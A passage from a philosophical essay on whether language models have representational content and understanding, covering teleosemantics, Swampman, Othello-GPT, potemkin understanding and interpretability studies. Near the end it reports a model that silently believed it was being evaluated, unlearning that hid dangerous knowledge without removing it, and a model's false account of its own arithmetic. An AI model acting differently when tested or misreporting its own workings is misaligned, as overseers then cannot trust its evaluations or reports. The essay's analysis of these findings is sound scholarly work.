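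Othello is an easy case, however, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge, because it has strict rules and a small, fixed set of things to keep track of. The list of moves also completely determines the position, so it never leaves a fact about the board open or gets one wrong. Ordinary text is full of mistakes. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that pre-training compares the network's prediction only with the word that came next. If the passage says something false, the network scores better by predicting the falsehood.

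Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that there are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so the most efficient way to predict all those descriptions is often to keep track of what they describe. They claim this only for limited domains, and they are right to be cautious. A network that has to predict both true and false remarks about bats needs to keep track of what people say about bats, which isn't always what is true of them.

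They rely more on training on people's preferences. When raters prefer accurate replies, training favours inner states that help the model say true things, and the success of those states then depends on how the world is. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* agrees that this stage of training tends to select against false or incoherent outputs because they are false or incoherent.

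*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disputes this, arguing that pre-training gives a network states that represent which words occur together, and that further training redirects those states towards human beliefs. Raters can reward only what they take to be true. If every rater thinks that bats are blind, a model that tracks the raters' opinion will score better than one that tracks the facts about bats. Where the raters are right, the fact and the opinion coincide, so the record of rewards can't show which one a state is about. Millikan's theory had the same problem with the frog and the infected fly.

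This is a strong objection, but it may wrongly apply to children too. A parent praises a child for saying "dog" only when the parent thinks there is a dog, yet nobody concludes that the child's word means "whatever my parents take for a dog". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, would answer that the child had dealings with animals before learning any words for them. Similarly, a frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, whatever anyone thinks of its performance. A language model, he argues, has no such dealings and depends on human raters for its connection to the world.

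The difference is real, and it suggests that a model's states are more securely about the world when the world can make them fail. For example, developers also reward models for writing code that passes tests, and a program that crashes has failed whatever a rater thinks of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about models that learn to control robots, since training can tie these models' inner states to success in handling objects.

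However, they don't think cameras or a body are enough. They think CLIP, a program that learns to match pictures with captions, is a poor candidate for having states about the world because its training rewards only the matching. SayCan uses a language model to break down instructions for a robot, but nobody retrained the model on how well the robot did, so the body adds nothing. If they are right, a chatbot that has only processed text may have states about cats, even though a program that has processed countless photographs of cats does not.

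That verdict on CLIP is hard to reconcile with their verdict on Othello-GPT. Predicting moves was useful training because it made the network keep track of discs, and matching photographs with captions should likewise make a network keep track of cats.

Another critic, Grindrod, finds it odd that so much should depend on preference training, a fairly marginal procedure that is not what makes language models impressive. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without this sort of connection to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to Grindrod that how good a model's output is and whether it means anything are separate questions. This is consistent, but it commits them to accepting that a model could perform perfectly and mean nothing.

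### Same weights, different pasts

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a model they call Swamp LLM, an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. If there are 10^11 weights, each stored in 16 bits, and every setting is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 2^1,600,000,000,000. Swamp LLM would respond to any question just as the trained model would. But they hold that its states wouldn't be about anything, because nothing in its past settles which of its outputs count as successes.

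In a variant, a network goes through only pre-training and by luck ends up with the same weights as a model that also had preference training. On their view, its states have only the content that pre-training can supply. Two networks with identical weights could then differ in how many of their states are about the world.

They add that Swamp LLM would begin to acquire functions with even a little further training. They also suggest that a model can acquire functions involving the world within a single conversation, without any change to its weights. For instance, someone gives it a few colour names with their numerical codes, and it works out how to continue the list. Swamp LLM would process the same list in exactly the same way, so if this sort of learning confers functions, Swamp LLM would acquire some in its first conversation. But this sort of learning seems to confer none, because the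 network simply runs, and none of its features persists as a result of past success.

When someone copies a trained model's weights, each number in the original determines the corresponding number in the copy, and people make copies because the original works. This fits Millikan's definition very well, so the copy's states should have the same functions as the original's. The point matters because companies run many copies of a model at once, so if copying destroyed functions, hardly anyone would ever have talked to a model that had them.

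The three possible sources of function give different results for the three networks:

| Source of function | Trained model | Plain copy | Network that matches by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, if training confers functions | Yes, through copying | No |
| The words it prints | Yes | Yes | In part: its list of words comes from a human language, but chance determines how it combines them |
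| What people use it for | Yes | Yes | Yes, once someone puts it to use |

The plain copy and the chance match could be stored on the same disk and be identical in every digit. On Millikan's view, only the copy would have states that are about the world, though examining the files would not show which was which. Anyone who rejects her verdict on Swampman will reject this one too.

### Exceptions that exist

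Papineau's defence of teleosemantics depends on Swampman being imaginary. In 2016 he wrote that if even one swampman existed, "teleosemantics would simply be false." Language models exist, and natural selection did not produce them.

They threaten the theory only if they fill the role of belief, and whether they do is disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. The consumer of Othello-GPT's state for D3 only computes legal moves and has no desires to satisfy, so the state is closer to a bee's dance than to a person's belief about an umbrella.

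If some AI systems do fill the role, the most popular response is to widen the theory so that training counts as the required history. Coelho Mollo and Millière do this, as do Goldstein and Levinstein. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, on which functions need not depend only on biological evolution. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* describes a project that starts with Word2Vec, a 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers.

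Papineau already accepts most of the case for counting training as the right kind of history. No gene spread because it gave people the concept of a toothpick, so he allows that learning within one lifetime can select ideas and give them functions. It is hard to see why training should be different. Both trace back to natural selection, even though engineers produced the training programs, because evolution produced the engineers as well as the brain's ways of learning.

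If Papineau widened the theory, he would still need a new account of what makes people, frogs and language models members of one kind. His 2022 argument relied on lineages that had evolved the same features separately. Language models share features with human thinkers partly because they learned from what humans wrote, which is closer to copying than to separate evolution.

A less popular response is that AI systems are fakes, as XYZ is fake water. Papineau's 2022 definition of a representational system implies this, since it mentions only animals and natural selection. But he applied the phrase "fake representer" to Swampman, not to AI. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach a similar verdict by arguing that AI systems lack intentions, and Cojocariu by arguing that they lack experience of the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that language models' states are about words and human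 beliefs, but that a system may be able to understand without having states about the world. If so, being a fake representer wouldn't be a serious defect.

Calling AI systems fakes also has a practical drawback. When researchers change Othello-GPT's state for a square, they can predict how its moves will change by treating that state as standing for what is on the square. If that isn't representation, they will need another word for states that support such predictions.

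The remaining possibility is that AI systems are counterexamples to the theory. Among recent writing on AI, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* comes closest to this view, since it sets aside training history in favour of what people now use a system for. But actual AI systems are weaker counterexamples than an actual Swampman would be. Papineau compares representation with watches. There would be little point in insisting that a watch need not have been designed, because every real watch was. Every real AI system also has a history of design and training. Such systems therefore count against a theory that requires natural selection specifically, but not against one that requires only some history in which states persisted because they worked.

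A harder case would be an untrained network whose engineer had calculated the right weights and typed them in. None of its inner states would be there because earlier ones had succeeded. They would still have derived functions from the engineer's plan, which might satisfy Millikan, but for Papineau they would be like the signs in a code, with only the meaning their designer gave them.

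## What does an AI system's performance show about whether it understands?

People who use a chatbot usually know little about how it was trained, so they judge it by its answers. A critic who says the answers only look like understanding may be comparing the system to fool's gold, in which case further tests can settle the question. The critic may instead be comparing it to XYZ, and then we would have to examine the system's inner workings or history to settle it.

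### Good definitions and bad rhymes

A teacher can find out whether a pupil understands what a haiku is by asking for a definition and perhaps an example or two. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) why such a short test works on people. People could misunderstand haiku in endless ways, but they make only a few kinds of mistake, and they make them consistently. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get that line wrong in every poem.

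Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a "keystone" if no human who misunderstood the concept would answer all of them correctly. Formally, an interpretation f of a concept classifies every relevant example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A minimal set of questions S is a keystone if any interpretation a human might have that agrees with f* on S also agrees with it everywhere else. But a machine might have an interpretation that no human would have, which could agree with f* on all of S and still differ from it elsewhere. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of that name.

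In one example, OpenAI's model GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote a verse that was meant to follow it but didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and recognize the mistake would be very unlikely to write such a verse.

To find out how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The published classification scores are twice those in the table because the researchers doubled them so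 that guessing would score 1.

| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

Guessing would misclassify half the examples, so an error rate of 27.5 per cent is poor for systems that could define nearly all the concepts. Later performance was only modestly better when the initial test required some correct classifications as well as a definition.

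The study is less convincing about how people would do on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry that the tasks were too hard with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, rather than with scores from human volunteers. Some tasks also required judgment, such as deciding whether Reddit posts showed a particular psychological bias. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy without noticing it in a friend's story.

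In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, less than 2 per cent. The researchers also had models write new questions, answer them and grade the answers. One model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its answer wrong.

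The grades in this last test were wrong about 31 per cent of the time on average, which Mancoridis and colleagues regard as a lower limit on how often potemkins occur. But the models also had to write slightly incorrect answers on purpose, and a model that accidentally wrote a correct one and then graded it as correct would count as having failed. Some of the 31 per cent may therefore come from mistakes in following the instructions.

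The seven models in the table date from 2024 or January 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so these error rates don't describe current systems. The reasoning about keystones still applies, even to a machine with a perfect score, because an exam designed for people is a good test of a machine only if the machine's possible misunderstandings resemble people's.

### A network that predicts orbits

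Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's force by itself. They built a network for this purpose, far smaller than a chatbot at 109 million weights, and trained it only on orbits.

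1. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote out the positions of the planets at regular intervals.
2. They trained the network to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never met, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means no error at all).
3. They gave it some further training in which the correct output was the force of gravity on the planet.
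4. They had it predict the force in other cases, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions.

Newton's formula is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When the researchers trained a simple predictor on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

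Nobody could work out a planet's mass, or the force on it, from its path alone, because planets of different masses can follow the same path around the sun. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test system in the further training. Only the distance then changed from one prediction to the next, and the network still failed.

The researchers also trained networks on Othello, the game Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves. When they gave these networks small new tasks that depended only on the board, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained a network to print the board, the printed board often had some discs in the wrong places but the same legal moves as the real one.

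This affects what Othello-GPT's inner states could represent on Millikan's theory. Training favoured those states because they helped to produce legal moves, which may not require the network to distinguish every board. A state that seems to mean "there is a black disc on D3" may therefore mean only that the board allows certain moves. Neel Nanda found that changing the state for a square changed the predicted moves, but that doesn't rule out this possibility, because the same result would be expected if the state represented only which moves the board allows.

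Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit failure to a few design choices, which made it look less like a limit on what networks can learn. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random list of numbers, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Training only partly repaired this. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions back from the trained lists, the fit had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. A network with such a poor map can't determine how far a planet is from the sun, so it can't compute a force that depends on that distance.

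Liu and colleagues gave their network coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that it would learn to cope with small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done. To get from there to Newton, they had to shorten its memory. Over a short interval Δt, the next position of a planet is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that can look back over a long stretch of orbit can ignore a and simply continue the curve. One that has only the last few positions has to work out a, and the networks with short memories did develop inner states that matched the gravitational force. These experiments used simpler data than the original study, with a single planet and a sun of fixed strength, but they show that the same general type of network can end up with either method.

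Both methods predict orbits well, so nobody could tell the two networks apart by asking for the next position, but they could by asking about forces. Whether something is like XYZ or only like fool's gold can therefore depend on which tests people think of running. Failing the question about forces wouldn't show that the network that fits ellipses understands nothing, since Kepler understood a good deal about orbits without knowing what caused them.

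### Proofs that nobody had written

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement mathematicians had been trying to settle since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The statement concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, each is a sum of n! products, or 3,628,800 products for ten rows, and only the signs differ. The minus signs make short cuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a number of steps that grows roughly as n³. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable short cut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it is not bounded by any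 fixed power of n.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, so their correctness doesn't depend on whether a human rater found them persuasive.

These proofs are much better evidence of understanding than a correct definition, because a long proof applies its definitions repeatedly. Some models could define a rhyme scheme but not follow it. A system that could similarly define the permanent but not use the concept would soon write a step that Lean rejected. The system also couldn't have looked the proofs up, since nobody had written them before. It could have tried random sequences of symbols until Lean accepted one, but there are too many possible sequences for this to be practical, just as there are too many possible conversations to build Block's table.

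Anyone who still says that AI systems only appear to understand mathematics, as pyrite only appears to be gold, should name a mathematical test that current systems fail, rather than cite error rates from 2025.

But the proofs are evidence about mathematics. Millikan's small chess machine played well and had no sense about magnetic fields, and a system's skill with permanents is a weak guide to whether it will recognise a sunk cost in someone's story. People could safely assume that a human mathematician who proved VP ≠ VNP could also explain the proof to a student and spot a mistake in a variant of it. If Mancoridis and colleagues are right about keystones, a machine needs a separate test for each of these abilities. A proof about permanents also can't show that any of the system's states are about cats or coconuts, because a proof can be correct whatever the physical world is like.

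### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They built a second network that approximately reproduced the model's activity but was easier to interpret, and used it to trace which internal patterns led to which others. They then checked the results by suppressing or replacing patterns in the original model.

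When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at once. One estimates the sum, going from patterns for "about 36" and "about 60" to a pattern for "the sum is about 92". The other uses only the last digits, going from a 6 and a 9 to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to explain by imitating what people had written, whereas its method of adding developed as training adjusted its weights.

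The model's false explanation is better evidence that its accounts of itself are unreliable than that it doesn't understand addition. People can't say how they recognise a face, and Millikan's bees don't understand their own dances. The model would presumably have described the school method whichever method it used, so its description doesn't help us find out how it adds. The same caution applies when a chatbot says that it understands, or that it doesn't.

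The model's use of the last-digit pattern outside arithmetic questions is evidence of understanding. The pattern was active while the model processed a list of academic references, one of which was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared around 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model predicted that year. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model used its component for adding last digits where addition was needed, even though the reference didn't mention a sum, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had only memorised answers to arithmetic questions.

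The researchers found something similar when they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although it also went directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, its answer became "Sacramento".

Results like these would answer Block's objection to his imaginary machine, since they show a system processing information rather than searching through stored replies. They wouldn't satisfy Searle, who would say that the patterns are only more symbols.

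### How much inspectors can see

The researchers chose the Dallas and 36 + 59 examples from their successes. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and it relied on a substitute network that didn't match the original exactly. The study can show that a model sometimes works in a certain way, but not how often.

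Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the study, has shifted its focus from explaining networks completely to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. Reading what a model writes may therefore become a poorer way to find out how it thinks, and Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve the tools that inspect its internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

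Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one network to describe patterns of a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the patterns from the descriptions. They used this tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which, as they put it, the model believed that it was being evaluated but did not say so. If a system can detect that it is being tested, its results may not reliably show how it behaves the rest of the time.

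This tool's descriptions also need checking, because training rewards a description for letting the second network rebuild the activity rather than for being true. The describing network also started as a copy of the model under study, so a reader who finds its descriptions convincing is again judging a language model by how its words sound. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings with independent methods for reasons like these.

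Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is more hopeful about explaining networks piece by piece. He argues that the field misread its early evidence that single neurons do many unrelated jobs. In his informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he reports that ordinary improvements to the design of one image-recognition network make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. Even if he is right about neurons, listing what each one responds to would only begin to explain how a model reasons.

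Poor performance can mislead too, so failing a test is no more conclusive than passing one. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous information about cybersecurity. Such models do badly when tested on it, but most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

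### Copying the marks

A hoverfly has yellow and black stripes like a wasp's but no sting. Stripes are a good sign of a sting among wasps, but hoverflies have them because birds avoid anything that looks like a wasp. Once people know why a hoverfly has stripes, they stop treating them as a reason to expect a sting.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, apply this reasoning to machines. If people met extraterrestrials that behaved in sophisticated ways, they could reasonably assume that these beings were conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious when equally capable creatures elsewhere were not. But Schwitzgebel and Pober hold that when people have designed a system to mimic the outward signs of consciousness, its behaviour doesn't justify the same assumption,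 though they don't conclude that the system isn't conscious.

Their argument is about consciousness, but one can extend it to understanding with a little probability theory. How far a mark should raise someone's confidence depends on the ratio

P(mark | the system understands) / P(mark | the system doesn't understand)

Fluent talk about a subject is evidence of understanding only if things that understand the subject are more likely to produce it than things that don't. If, to use invented figures, 90 per cent of things that understand a subject can talk fluently about it and only 1 per cent of things that don't understand it can, the ratio is 90 and fluent talk is excellent evidence. If engineers then learn to build systems that talk fluently whether or not they understand, so that 90 per cent of things that don't understand can do it too, the ratio falls to 1 and fluent talk is no evidence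 at all. A well-phrased definition is therefore weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a student, because the model learned from a great many definitions that people had written.

The same principle limits the mimicry argument, because some marks are much harder than others to produce without understanding. No proof of VP ≠ VNP existed for a system to imitate. A system might have picked up the style of a proof from human examples, but Lean would not have accepted a proof for its style alone. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) acknowledge that their arguments don't apply to AI built on principles other than mimicry. Present language models are a mixture, because developers train them first to continue human text and then to produce results that work, such as code that passes its tests. The mimicry argument therefore has more force against a chatbot that talks about its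 feelings than against one that finds the error in a program.

For Schwitzgebel and Pober, a mark's history affects only how good it is as evidence. They can accept that a mimic has what the mark normally indicates if other evidence turns up, whereas for Millikan the wrong history would rule that out. A functionalist can therefore accept the mimicry argument without giving up functionalism.

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski and colleagues defend describing language models in mental terms. They call the view that at least some such descriptions are accurate or appropriate "inflationism", and its denial "deflationism". Deflationists commonly use two strategies. One is to point out that a model fails on tasks close to the ones it does well, as in the potemkin study. The other is to explain its successes by something that seems to leave no room for a mind, such as training to predict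 the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that neither strategy is decisive, largely because both beg the question.

Inflationists hold that a system could predict words by having beliefs. If they are right, the fact that a system predicts words doesn't show that it has no beliefs. Human speech can also be explained in terms of nerve cells, and nobody thinks this shows that people lack beliefs. Similarly, failures on nearby tasks may show only that a system understands a subject patchily or in an unfamiliar way.

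This reply works against someone who claims to have proved that language models have no mental states, but it is weaker against the mimicry argument, which only removes the presumption that they have them. The two sides are also closer than their titles suggest, because Grzankowski and colleagues defend only a modest inflationism. They accept attributing a mental state to a language model if doing so is metaphysically undemanding, meaning that it assumes little about what the state fundamentally is. For example, saying that a chatbot knows the capital of Texas assumes much less than saying that it feels pain.

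Millikan's followers would deny that belief is an undemanding state. If having a belief requires a history of selection, then someone who attributes one is making a claim about the past, even if they don't realise it. Modest inflationism therefore assumes that belief isn't like water. Grzankowski and colleagues may well be right about that, but using their view against Millikan would also beg the question.

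### When a system passes every test

Suppose a system eventually passes all of these tests. It uses every concept it can define and applies what it has learned to new problems, and inspectors find that its inner states have the causes and effects of beliefs. A functionalist would say that the system understands and that nothing remains to be found out. On this view, if engineers produced the system by training it to copy people, then copying people is a way to produce understanding.

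A follower of Millikan could agree with the functionalist about this system, but for a different reason. Millikan regards the right present properties as an excellent sign of the right history, and the system has a history of selection if training counts as one. The two would disagree about a network that had the same weights by chance, which nobody will ever encounter.

They could still disagree about real systems when something goes wrong. Engineers might compress the model that added 36 and 59 to save memory, after which its last-digit component sometimes takes a 6 and a 9 and gives 4 instead of 5. It seems obvious that the model now makes mistakes in addition, but it could also be described as correctly carrying out a slightly different operation. Millikan's follower can explain why the first description is right: training preserved that component because it gave correct last digits,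 so adding is what it is for. A functionalist has to find the standard of correctness in the model as it is now. If other parts of the model check sums and would reject the 4, then the 4 is an error by a standard within the model. Otherwise, the functionalist can appeal to what users want, but that standard comes from outside the model.

A functionalist and a follower of Millikan might also disagree about what a state is about. Suppose the model whose raters all thought that bats were blind has an inner state that leads it to say so. After reading a zoology paper showing that bats can see, it stops saying that they are blind, although it still correctly predicts that most people think so. The functionalist would take this as strong evidence that the state was about bats and not about the raters' opinions. Millikan's follower would ask whether the state had to match the facts about bats or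 the raters' opinions for the model to succeed in training. If it only ever had to match the opinions, it was about those, however sensibly the model now responds to zoology. The functionalist can answer the question by experimenting on the finished model, but Millikan's follower also needs the record of its training, which outsiders usually can't see.
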